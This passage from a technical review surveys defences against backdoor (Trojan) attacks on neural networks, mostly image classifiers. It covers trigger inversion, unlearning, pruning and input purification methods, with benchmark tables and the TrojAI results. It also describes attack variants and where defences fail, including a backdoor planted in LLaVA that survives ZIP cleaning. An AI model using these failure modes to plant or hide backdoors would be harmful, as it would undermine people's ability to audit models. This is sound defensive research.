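Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six Trojaned image classifiers. They planted four of the Trojans by poisoning the training data, with a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two classifiers were face recognisers from the designers of the "Trojan Attack", which builds a trigger to strongly activate particular neurons. Their triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six Trojaned networks and below 2 for all their clean counterparts. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels in one face recogniser and one label in another.

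They then repaired the networks by unlearning. For most of the networks, they took 10% of the original training images, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained for one epoch. As a control, they did the same training without adding triggers. The table gives the size of each mask and the ASR of the real trigger.

| Network | Real mask | Recovered mask | ASR before | ASR after unlearning | ASR after control |
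|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.7 | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311.2 | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574.2 | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Clean accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on traffic signs and 0.9 on digits, and rose on all four face recognisers. In the first four networks, nearly all of the repair came from using the recovered trigger, since the same amount of clean training barely affected the Trojan. In the last two, clean training alone achieved most or all of the repair. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that the Trojan Attack depends on a few finely tuned neurons, which ordinary training easily disturbs.

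The recovered trigger can also guide pruning. The defender ranks neurons by how much more they respond to images with the recovered trigger than to clean ones, then removes the highest-ranked first until the network no longer responds to the trigger. The decoy neurons of the pruning-aware attack should not affect this ranking, because they are dormant on both clean and triggered images.

Pruning about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of the traffic-sign network reduced the ASR to nearly 0% and lowered accuracy by 5 points. In the YouTube Face network, where that layer had only 160 neurons, pruning it lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points and reduced the ASR to below 1% in all four networks trained on poisoned data. The defender has to find the right layer by experiment.

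Some variations on the attack weakened detection more than repair. On traffic signs, the anomaly index stopped working once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, or once the attacker had infected more than 8 of the 43 labels. Even with every label infected, unlearning all the recovered triggers reduced the average ASR to 2.8%. When nine triggers shared one target label, each search found only one, but three rounds of searching and unlearning brought the ASR of all nine below 5%. If a trigger works only on images from one class, the defender has to run a separate search for each pair of source and target labels.

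### TABOR and the problem of false triggers

A gradient search always returns something, even from a clean network. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, studied the false triggers that come out of the Neural Cleanse search and added penalties for four kinds:

- Overly large triggers, which have many non-zero values in the mask.
- Scattered triggers, in which neighbouring mask values differ sharply.
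- Triggers that block the main object. Blanking out the area under the mask should let the network recognise the image correctly, so the search penalises masks for which it doesn't.
- Triggers that cover the real one but extend beyond it. The trigger should produce the target label on its own, with the rest of the image blank.

They also replaced the mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines these properties. In their tests, which varied the size, shape and position of the trigger, Neural Cleanse often missed the Trojan and raised a false alarm on a clean network. This seems to conflict with the results of Wang, Yao and colleagues, who detected squares of many sizes, as well as triangles and checkerboards, on the same traffic-sign dataset. Differences in training or search settings may explain this.

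Guo and colleagues also used the F1 score to measure how well the recovered mask overlapped the real one. The score combines the share of the recovered area that is correct with the share of the real trigger that was found, and a perfect match scores 1. On traffic signs, TABOR averaged 0.64 over 20 triggers and Neural Cleanse averaged 0.45. On larger photographs from ImageNet, TABOR averaged 0.64 for plain squares but only 0.21 for a Firefox logo, so it often recovered only a fragment of a complicated trigger.

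TABOR improves the search partly by assuming more about the attacker. It searches only for geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of an image, on the grounds that a trigger in the middle would hide the object. An attacker could still use a different shape or position.

### Triggers that are not patches

A mask and a pattern cannot describe every trigger. The WaNet attack slightly warps the whole image, so which pixels change, and to what colours, depends on the image. Other attacks apply an Instagram filter or reduce the number of colour levels. Two methods from one research team extend the search to such triggers.

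The first, FeatureRE, looks inside the network. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, observed that triggered images produce similar values in a small group of neurons, whatever else the images contain. The toy network behaves in the same way: h is 1 in every image with lit corners, whether the image shows an A or a B. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network, F, to alter whole images, and at the same time learns a mask m over the neurons of a late layer. It minimises the target label's loss on the mixed features

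- (1 − m) × features of a clean image + m × average features of images altered by F

FeatureRE searches for a trigger under three constraints. The altered images must resemble the originals, the masked neurons must respond consistently to the altered images, and the mask must cover no more than about 5% of the layer. If the recovered trigger produces the target label more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE classifies the network as Trojaned.

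With ten clean images per class, it correctly classified about 93% of networks as clean or Trojaned. TABOR scored between 50% and 53% on filter, warping and input-specific triggers in CIFAR-10 networks. Half of the networks were clean, so this was no better than guessing.

FeatureRE repairs a network by reversing the sign of the masked neurons' outputs, without any training. Across five networks, this reduced the average ASR from 96.8% to 0.3% and hardly changed clean accuracy. As with the correction methods, a network with a low ASR can still misclassify triggered images. In the toy network, reversing the sign of h means that a triggered A image is classified correctly, but it also subtracts 20 from the B score of a triggered B image, which is then misclassified as A.

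The second method, UNICORN, keeps the mask and pattern but applies them to a transformed version of the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, define a triggered image as

- φ⁻¹((1 − m) × φ(x) + m × t)

where x is the clean image, φ transforms it into another representation, t is a pattern in that representation, and φ⁻¹ transforms the result back into pixels. If φ does nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN learns φ and its inverse as two neural networks, together with m and t. It also requires the altered image to look like the original and the internal response to the trigger to produce the target label when combined with features from other images. This last condition matters a great deal. Without it, the average success rate of the recovered triggers in one set of tests fell from 94% to 65%.

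| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.4% | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.5% | 65.0% | 94.6% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 61.9% | 64.9% | 100.0% |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 55.8% | 49.0% | 99.3% |

These figures, from a CIFAR-10 network, are success rates for the recovered trigger, not for the attacker's trigger after a repair. They show that UNICORN can find changes that control the network. But a more flexible search can also find adversarial changes unrelated to the Trojan, so a high success rate alone does not show that the search has found the attacker's trigger.

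BTI-DBF starts from the opposite direction, by identifying the features that the network needs for its ordinary task. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, propose using the recovered trigger either to fine-tune the network or to remove the trigger from inputs. As *BAN* (2024) describes the method, it first learns a mask m over the features by minimising

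- loss using the features × m − loss using the features × (1 − m)

The features that the mask m keeps, called the benign features, should be enough to classify clean images correctly, and the features it leaves out should not be enough. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter images so that the benign features stay the same and the other features change as much as possible. The defender doesn't have to guess the trigger's size or shape.

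The first step can fail because nothing limits the size of m. The optimisation can lower the loss by keeping every feature, which leaves none in which to look for the Trojan. *BAN* reports that it corrected this failure by replacing the step with its own way of separating features. BTI-DBF also assumes that benign and Trojan features can be separated. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested it on a faint pattern that covers the whole image. The generated images were spread almost evenly over the classes, so BTI-DBF had recovered nothing that led to a consistent target.

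### Reconstructing the effect instead of the trigger

A defender may not need an input pattern at all. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, work with the values that enter the network's last layer. For each class k, they look for the smallest shift s that, added to these values, would make the network assign every clean image to k:

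- minimise the length of s, subject to (w_k − w_j) · (z + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image and every other class j

Here z is the image's set of values before the last layer, and w_k and w_j are the last layer's weights for the two classes. The formula omits the layer's constant terms. Unlike a search through pixels, this problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

The target class should need an unusually short shift. The method measures how many standard deviations each class's shift length is from the average and flags a class whose length is far enough below it. In CIFAR-10 networks, the target class was at least 2.35 standard deviations below the average for all six attacks, compared with 1.48 for the lowest class in a clean network. The threshold depends on the dataset. The lowest class in a clean Tiny ImageNet network was 2.45 standard deviations below the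 average, so the experimenters set the threshold there at 3.5 below instead of 2. A defender who has only one network and doesn't know whether it is clean would find it harder to choose a threshold.

To repair the network, they fine-tuned it to classify clean images correctly both with and without the target class's shift. This left an average ASR of 2.4% on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on traffic signs. Iwahana and colleagues describe their method as outperforming existing defences, but by their own averages FT-SAM did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 2.0% and higher accuracy. On traffic signs, another fine-tuning method, SAU, left an ASR of only 0.1%, though it lost about a point more accuracy.

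The same tests also covered two of the correction methods, FT-SAM and FST. FT-SAM left an average ASR of 34% on traffic signs, and a simple patch trigger still succeeded 100% of the time. FST left an ASR of 40% on traffic signs, although its designers had measured 0.5% on CIFAR-10. Reconstructing the trigger's effect gave more consistent results across these two datasets than either method.

Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, or I-BAU, is halfway between reversing a trigger and correcting the model without one. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, train the network's weights θ to minimise

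- the largest average loss on x + δ, for any change δ within a size limit

I-BAU resembles FT-SAM, except that its perturbation δ changes the images instead of the weights. It applies the same δ to every clean image x, like a universal trigger. But I-BAU never identifies a target label, and δ only has to make the network give wrong answers, so it may not look like the attacker's trigger. The worst δ also changes during training.

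A simple version would alternate between finding δ and training on the altered images. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times and found that the ASR fell slowly and erratically. I-BAU instead takes into account that changing the weights also changes the worst δ:

- full gradient = direct effect of the weights on the loss + (change in δ as the weights change) × (effect of δ on the loss)

In the original I-BAU paper, the method still worked with only 100 clean images, while six other defences gave unacceptable results. In the FeatureRE paper's tests with ten images per class, I-BAU reduced the average attack success rate to 7.3%, but clean accuracy fell by about 5 points. Attacks using an Instagram filter as the trigger still succeeded 18% of the time. I-BAU would also miss the original toy Trojan, because its search starts from an unchanged image, where the dark corners provide no gradient.

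### Does the recovered pattern have to match the real one?

A recovered trigger can help repair the model even if it does not look the same as the attacker's. Wang, Mei and colleagues note that a Trojaned network usually responds to a range of patterns similar to the attacker's, so an approximate trigger can activate the same behaviour. In the Neural Cleanse tests on the PubFig network, the recovered mask was less than a third the size of the real one, but unlearning it still reduced the ASR from 97% to 6%. Unlearning the attacker's own trigger worked better, reducing the ASR to 1.4%. In the YouTube Face network, the ASR was 6.7% after unlearning the recovered trigger and 0% after unlearning the attacker's.

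A recovered trigger's effect on the network's neurons seems to matter more than its appearance. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared how strongly the real and recovered triggers activated the neurons most involved in each Trojan. In the four networks trained on poisoned data, the recovered trigger produced 74% to 89% of the real trigger's average activation. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it produced only about half, and it appeared in a different part of the image.

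This mismatch undermined pruning in the Trojan Square network. After the experimenters removed 30% of the neurons, the recovered trigger worked only 10% of the time, but the real one still worked 87% of the time. The recovered trigger's success rate is the closest thing to an ASR that a defender can measure, so the failed repair would have looked nearly complete. On traffic signs, the two rates fell together during pruning, and a defender could have used the recovered trigger's rate as a guide to the real one's.

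The toy network suggests how this can also happen during unlearning. A recovered trigger that raises h to just over 0.35 is only just strong enough to change the answer from A to B. Lowering the weight from 20 to 19 makes the network answer A again on that trigger, but the real trigger raises h to 1 and still adds 19 to the B score. Training normally continues after the answer becomes correct and may lower the weight further, but the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. A defender can reduce the risk by also unlearning stronger versions of the recovered trigger.

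Cleaning inputs requires a closer match between the recovered trigger and the real one, because the defender has to remove the attacker's actual pattern from the image. *REFINE* tested BTI-DBF on two attacks. BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets patch well and cleaned the triggered images. For the Blended attack, whose trigger covers the whole image, the recovered pattern was very different from the real one, and the cleaning worked poorly. A cleaning system trained on the wrong pattern can damage the useful parts of an image and leave the trigger in place.

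### Results from the TrojAI programme

In the TrojAI competition, three research groups, led by Purdue University, the research institute SRI and Indiana University, used trigger inversion to detect Trojans acceptably well in 17 rounds, more than half of the total. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen Trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

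| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.95 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.79 |
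| Named-entity recognition, May 2021 | 0.92 | – | 0.83 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | – | 0.84 |
| Language "summary" round, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | – | 1.00 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | – | 1.00 | – |
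| Android apps, November 2023 | – | 0.99 | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | 0.71 | – |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Purdue's AUC was at least 0.90 in every round for which it has a result, and those rounds included several kinds of task. But AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models, so a detector with a high AUC can still give poor probabilities. TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and answering "50%" every time would score 0.69. Indiana's detector scored 6.19 in August 2020, so its probabilities were much worse than answering "50%" for every model.

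Some of the perfect scores don't come from recovering a trigger. SRI's method for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to act by trial and error, measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to small changes in its input. SRI's method for language models looks for sequences that a model has memorised unusually strongly. The table is therefore better evidence for Trojan detection in general than for trigger inversion, and it doesn't measure repair.

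The Purdue group developed Ex-Ray to reduce false alarms from natural Trojans. It checks whether a recovered trigger merely reproduces the ordinary differences between two classes and, if so, treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

The programme also identified limits of inversion that better filtering does not remove. Inversion relies on a small, consistent trigger, takes a lot of computation and careful tuning, and can work poorly when several triggers share a target label. It can also fail when a trigger looks just like a pattern in ordinary data, because the defender then cannot tell from the recovered pattern that an attacker put it there.

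## How does cleaning the input stop a Trojan from firing?

Input bypassing puts a cleaning program g in front of the network f and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Given an image x, the system outputs f(g(x)) instead of f(x). The cleaner must destroy any trigger in x while keeping enough of the image for the network to recognise what it shows, and these two goals conflict.

If g blanks the lit corners of a triggered A image, h falls to 0 and A wins by 7 to 0. The toy network also tolerates some mistakes by g. If g mistakenly blanks three of the A pixels in a clean image, A still wins by 4 to 0. But if the attacker had blended a faint pattern into all 16 pixels, there would be no patch to blank, and blanking every pixel would leave both classes with a score of 0.

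Some cleaners therefore look for a patch and remove it, while others alter the whole image and then try to restore what they damaged.

### Finding the patch and removing it

A trigger has to influence the output strongly, which makes it visible to tools that explain a network's decisions. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, built a cleaner on this idea. It handles each image in four steps:

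1. Run the image through the network and note the predicted class.
2. Use Grad-CAM, a standard explanation tool, to make a heatmap of the regions that favoured that class. Grad-CAM gives each feature map in the last convolutional layer a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over that map. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero.
3. Cover the most influential region with a grey box.
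4. Fill in the box with a second neural network, so that it matches the rest of the image ("inpainting").

Filling the box matters because leaving it grey can lower accuracy by as much as 10%. The inpainting network learns from unlabelled images with grey boxes in random places. It is trained against two other networks that classify images as real or inpainted, one using the whole image and the other only the filled region. The defender removes as much of the heatmap as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on clean test images below 2%.

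Doan and colleagues tested Februus on image classifiers for small photographs, German and Belgian traffic signs, and faces. The triggers were objects that could appear in a real scene, including a flower, a Post-it note and a flag on a T-shirt.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
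| German signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.8% | 95.1% | 96.6% |
| Belgian signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.0% | 95.6% | 97.0% |
| Faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 91.8% |

After cleaning, the network classified most of the triggered images correctly, which many of the repairs in earlier sections did not achieve. It classified cleaned traffic signs more accurately if they had carried a trigger than if they had not. This is probably because Februus removes the most influential region of an image, which is the trigger on a triggered sign but part of the sign itself on a clean one. In the toy network, a heatmap for a clean A image would likewise point to the A pixels, so Februus would remove some of the evidence the network needs to recognise the A.

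Februus can remove a large trigger more easily than it can restore the image behind it. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German sign, cleaning still cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.9%, but accuracy fell to 80.6% because the inpainting network had to fill in too much of the image. Februus was also less effective against a Trojan that responded only to 50 of the 170 people in the face dataset, reducing the ASR from 98% to 15%. Removing a larger region would have lowered the ASR further but also reduced accuracy.

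Februus needs the network's gradients, so it can't protect a model that a company offers only as an online service. A "black-box" defence works with the network's outputs alone. NEO, which Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, introduced, finds the trigger by trial and error:

1. Find the image's dominant colour by sorting its pixels into three colour groups and taking the centre of the largest.
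2. Place a square of that colour at up to 400 random positions, and note where it changes the network's output.
3. For each such position, cut out the pixels under the square and paste them in the same place on clean images. If the output changes for most of them, the pixels contain a trigger.
4. Cover that position in later images too. If this changes the output, repeat the pasting test before accepting the new answer.

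The pasting test separates real triggers from ordinary parts of the image that the square happened to cover. In a trial with 450 clean and 50 triggered faces, covering parts of the image raised 39 false alarms. Pasting eliminated all of them and kept all 43 triggers that NEO had found. On US traffic signs, pasting reduced the false alarms from 15 to 8 but also discarded two real triggers, leaving NEO with 38 of the 50.

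Udeshi and colleagues report a remaining ASR of 0% for digits, 1.9% for faces and 7.1% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign figure matches their result for a flower trigger, the best result among three triggers. After cleaning, the network still classified 14% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits, and 13% of those with a picture of a bomb. It made the same mistake on 5% of stop signs without a trigger, so the Trojan did not cause all of these errors. Accuracy on the triggered stop signs recovered to between 74% and 81%, compared with 92% on those without a trigger.

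NEO assumes that a small square can cover the whole trigger and that the trigger always appears in the same place. The toy trigger breaks the first assumption because a small square can cover only one of its two lit corners. Covering one corner is enough to turn h off and change the answer from B to A, but pasting that corner onto a clean A image does nothing, because h needs both. NEO would therefore classify the corner as a false alarm and leave the image unchanged. Udeshi and colleagues themselves list distributed triggers as NEO's weakness.

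### Blurring, shrinking and filtering

A cleaner doesn't have to find the trigger if it can disrupt any trigger the image might contain. Shrinking or flipping an image moves the trigger away from the position the network was trained to respond to, and blurring mixes it with its surroundings. If blurring halves the brightness of each lit corner in the toy image, the two corners add up to 1 and h is 0. The blur also spreads light from the A pixels into their neighbours, some of which may be B pixels, so A's lead over B shrinks.

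Reese and colleagues report that a team from Boston University used blurring in a TrojAI round on repairing image classifiers. The team relied on the observation that triggers tend to be high-frequency patterns. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, in which gradual changes of brightness correspond to low frequencies and sharp edges to high ones. Gaussian blurring, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, weakens the high frequencies. In a variant, the team removed the high frequencies directly and then reversed the transform to recover an image. The programme's final report gives no separate score for either version.

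Some triggers have no sharp edges. WaNet warps the image smoothly, and another attack that Wang and colleagues describe adds sinusoidal stripes. A filter that removes only high frequencies would probably leave wide stripes almost intact.

These methods can also damage the image badly. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads the space around it. On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets patch, ShrinkPad cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 2.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 88% to 58%.

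ShrinkPad failed against PhysicalBA, an attack that trains the network on transformed versions of the trigger so that the trigger still works when photographed from a different distance or angle. PhysicalBA succeeded on 91% of shrunken CIFAR-10 images. On Imagenette, a ten-category set of larger photographs, shrinking raised the attack's success rate from 69% to 85%.

### Restoring the image after damaging it

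If a strong transformation removes the trigger but ruins the image, the image can be repaired afterwards. The autoencoder in the 2017 digit test removed the trigger and repaired the image in one step, but it could reproduce only the kind of image it was trained on. Newer cleaners use generative models trained on large, varied collections of photographs.

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called ZIP. It applies a linear transformation such as blurring to the image, then restores the image with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic image by removing a little noise at a time. "Zero-shot" means the method needs no examples of the attack and no knowledge of which inputs are clean.

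A diffusion model left to itself would produce a realistic image of something else. ZIP prevents this by dividing the image into two parts:

- restored image = what the transformation preserves (taken from the input) + what the transformation erases (supplied by the diffusion model)

If the transformation averages each block of four pixels, the restored image must have the same average in every block as the input, and the diffusion model determines only how the four pixels differ from one another. ZIP imposes this condition repeatedly as the model removes the noise.

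ZIP is vulnerable when part of the trigger survives the transformation. The exact equation has a term for the surviving part, but ZIP leaves it out because the defender doesn't know the trigger. Shi and colleagues state that the resulting error stays within a small bound and does not grow exponentially from step to step. But a small error in the image can still activate a Trojan. In the block example, a patch of solid colour that fills several blocks keeps its average in each one, so ZIP would treat that colour as part of the original picture.

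Something like this may explain why ZIP weakened an attack in *BadToken* (2025) without eliminating it. *BadToken* planted a Trojan in LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, and cleaned the inputs with ZIP. The restored images looked faithful to the originals but retained features of the trigger that activated the Trojan, particularly when the trigger was a patch.

BDMAE damages less of the image. It looks for suspicious regions and replaces only those, using a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of an image. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, it reduced the ASR of a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 to 0.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.4 points. But when the trigger was a cartoon picture mixed faintly into the whole image, the ASR stayed at 97% because, as in the toy example, there was no patch to replace.

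Other cleaners try to adapt to the trigger. SampDetox adds weak noise to the whole image and stronger noise where it detects a highly visible trigger, then restores the image with a diffusion model. DataElixir cleans only the images it detects as triggered. *BDFirewall* (2025), which describes earlier black-box purification as incomplete and requiring a lot of computation, cleans in stages, each suited to triggers of a different visibility. According to Yu and colleagues, it needs some clean images to set its detection thresholds, and a defender may not have any from the right task.

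### SemPurify: using the image's content as a guide

Yu and colleagues argue that generative cleaners still change fine details. In their examples, ZIP alters people, parachutes and statues, and DataElixir alters a face. Their own method, SemPurify, records what the image contains before damaging it, and uses that record to guide the restoration:

1. An image-tagging model called RAM examines the original input. It produces a list of tags, such as "church" and "tower", and an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that captures finer visual detail.
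2. A transformation such as blurring disrupts the trigger.
3. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, rebuilds the image. The blurred version guides its layout, while the tags and the embedding guide its content.

The tagger also receives the trigger, but it doesn't contain the Trojan. In one example, a patch made the classifier label a church as a dog. The patch added two tags to the tagger's description, "daylight" and "lead to", neither related to dogs. This protection depends on the tagger being trustworthy, which Yu and colleagues assume.

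The tests covered SemPurify and five earlier cleaners on ResNet-34 classifiers with five types of trigger: an ordinary patch, the PhysicalBA patch, blended noise, a blended cartoon and the WaNet warp. The attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data. None of the cleaners had access to clean images from the task or to the network's internals. The table gives average percentages for attack success rate (ASR), clean accuracy and accuracy on triggered images, in that order.

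| Cleaner | CIFAR-10 | German signs | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 / 89.4 / 10.1 | 99.8 / 98.1 / 5.9 | 89.9 / 86.2 / 18.8 |
| ShrinkPad | 21.9 / 65.3 / 43.5 | 8.5 / 51.4 / 44.7 | 20.3 / 77.8 / 58.5 |
| BDMAE | 40.3 / 88.3 / 45.9 | 26.2 / 97.3 / 65.7 | 35.7 / 80.7 / 44.8 |
| ZIP | 2.7 / 75.7 / 71.7 | 6.8 / 81.3 / 75.3 | 6.6 / 81.3 / 78.8 |
| DataElixir | 1.3 / 88.6 / 68.9 | 13.6 / 94.8 / 34.3 | 34.4 / 86.3 / 55.7 |
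| SampDetox | 0.9 / 78.1 / 74.5 | 5.3 / 51.9 / 47.0 | 29.4 / 85.7 / 59.1 |
| SemPurify | 1.2 / 86.3 / 85.0 | 2.4 / 90.8 / 85.8 | 3.2 / 83.7 / 82.6 |

SemPurify is the most consistent of the six, and its advantage is clearest in the last figure of each group. With DataElixir, about half of the triggered traffic signs received a label that was neither the attacker's nor the correct one.

SemPurify still lowers accuracy on clean traffic signs by an average of seven percentage points. For the network with the WaNet Trojan, clean accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. BDMAE also preserves images better by one measure, because it leaves most of the image untouched. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, cleaned versions of ordinary images scored 0.93 with BDMAE, 0.86 with SemPurify and 0.70 with ZIP.

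A further test on Imagenette compared tags and an embedding as guidance, separately and together. Against the blended cartoon, restoring with the tags alone cut the ASR to 0.3%, but clean accuracy was only 57%, because a few words can't describe an image precisely. The embedding alone raised clean accuracy to 73%, with an ASR of 7%. Using both gave 79% clean accuracy and a 6% ASR. The more detail a cleaner keeps from the input, the more of the trigger it risks keeping too. Better guidance reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it.

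SemPurify also worked on two other kinds of image model. In CLIP, which matches images to text, a Trojan succeeded at least 98% of the time on each of two datasets. SemPurify reduced this to 0.2% on one and 3.2% on the other, and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. In a network that sharpens low-resolution images, the Trojan made the output resemble an image the attacker picked. SemPurify cut the similarity to that image from 0.86 to 0.20, but it also reduced the similarity of ordinary outputs to the correct image from 0.89 to 0.78.

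SemPurify's own developers ran all of these comparisons, and they used very small patches. A 2-by-2-pixel patch covers 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, and a 9-by-9-pixel patch covers 0.1% of an Imagenette image. The flower in the Februus test on CIFAR-10 covered 6%. Blurring destroys a tiny patch much more easily than a large one, so the results are weak evidence of how SemPurify would handle a sticker on a stop sign.

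### The Trojan remains in the weights

Bypassing leaves the toy network's weight on h at 20, so the defence depends on how well it cleans each image. If a cleaner dims each lit corner only to 0.7, h is 0.4 and the B score gains 8, which is enough to exceed A's 7, so the attack still succeeds.

The Trojan can also fire on any input that reaches the network without passing through the cleaner. Another program in the same company might call the network directly, or a customer might copy the weights without the preprocessing code. A developer might retrain the network for a new task, and the *BadNets* experiments showed that a Trojan can survive retraining. The retrained network would also need a cleaner, possibly a different one, because an inpainting network trained to restore faces may not work on traffic signs.

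A triggered image can pass through the defence without being cleaned. Shi and colleagues suggest detecting suspicious images first and cleaning only those to save time, because otherwise every query has to wait for the diffusion model. DataElixir works this way. Against the blended-noise attack on Imagenette, it barely changed clean accuracy, but the ASR was still 97%. Yu and colleagues attribute such results to the detector missing triggered images, which the system then passes on unchanged.

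Most cleaners, including Februus, ZIP and SemPurify, also treat clean and triggered images alike, so a user who sees only the final answers can't tell whether an attack has taken place. NEO is an exception because it saves the pixels that changed the output. A defender with access to the weights could paste those pixels onto correctly labelled images and train the network on them to unlearn the trigger, which would repair the network rather than only clean its inputs.

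## What does each strategy require, and what does it cost?

A defender can use a recovered trigger to repair a network only if they are free to change it. Many are not, and others lack the clean data or computing time that a method needs. The table gives the usual requirements and drawbacks of each strategy.

| Strategy | Access to the weights | Right to change them | Clean data | Beliefs about the trigger | One-off computing | Cost per query | Typical loss of clean accuracy |
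|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model correction | Yes | Yes | Labelled images, often 1% to 5% of the training set | Few | Seconds to minutes | None | 0 to 5 points |
| Trigger-based reversing | Yes, for a gradient search | Yes, for the repair | Images for the search, labels for the repair | Usually small and consistent, with few target labels | Minutes to days | None | 0 to 5 points |
| Input bypassing | Often none | No | None, or unlabelled images | A patch the cleaner can find, or a pattern that blurring destroys | None, or training a restoration network | 5 milliseconds to 15 seconds | 0 to 7 points for the better cleaners |

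The accuracy figures for the two kinds of repair apply when the clean data is suitable and the network has a Trojan. If either condition is not met, the loss of accuracy can be several times larger.

Some defenders can avoid all these drawbacks by discarding a suspicious model and getting another. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out that this is often difficult. The task may be too unusual for other suppliers, or the defender may depend on one particular pretrained model or lack the original training data.

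### Access to the model, and beliefs about the trigger

*Beyond Small Patches* distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box defender has all the model's parameters and perhaps its training data. A grey-box defender has less, such as part of the parameters, some validation data or a substitute model. A black-box defender, such as a customer of an online service, can only send inputs and read outputs.

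A customer with only black-box access cannot correct the model or use gradient-based inversion, because both require the model's weights. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) notes that STRIP, a tool for detecting triggered inputs, needs the model's score for each class. Even STRIP is therefore unusable when the interface returns only the winning label.

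A defender can still search for a trigger without gradients. *DeBackdoor* (2025) does this with simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate, keeps those that improve it, and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse to avoid getting stuck. The search returns a trigger, its target label and its success rate. In tests on eight attacks and five datasets, it detected Trojans better than methods with fewer restrictions. A customer who finds a trigger this way still can't repair the model, but they can stop using it, or block or clean inputs that contain the trigger.

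Searching without gradients can take many queries. In the toy network, a clean A image has nine dark pixels, and a defender who sees only labels could find the corners within 36 queries by lighting those pixels two at a time. A 32-by-32 image has 523,776 pairs of pixels, and a real trigger may need more than two pixels. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) studies the smallest number of label-only queries that any search needs, in the worst case, to find a trigger with at least a given attack success rate (ASR). It shows that two search problems can need different numbers of queries even when they match in how effective the candidate triggers are and how likely a query is to return each label. A defender therefore can't work out a query budget from those figures alone.

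Input cleaners also differ in the access they need. Februus computes gradients but changes nothing in the network, so it suits a buyer who may inspect a model but not alter it. NEO works by trial and error and can need up to 400 queries for one image, which matters if the supplier charges for each call. TRIM, introduced in *Beyond Small Patches*, also makes extra queries to check whether reconstructing a suspicious region changes the prediction. ZIP and SemPurify clean the image without querying the model.

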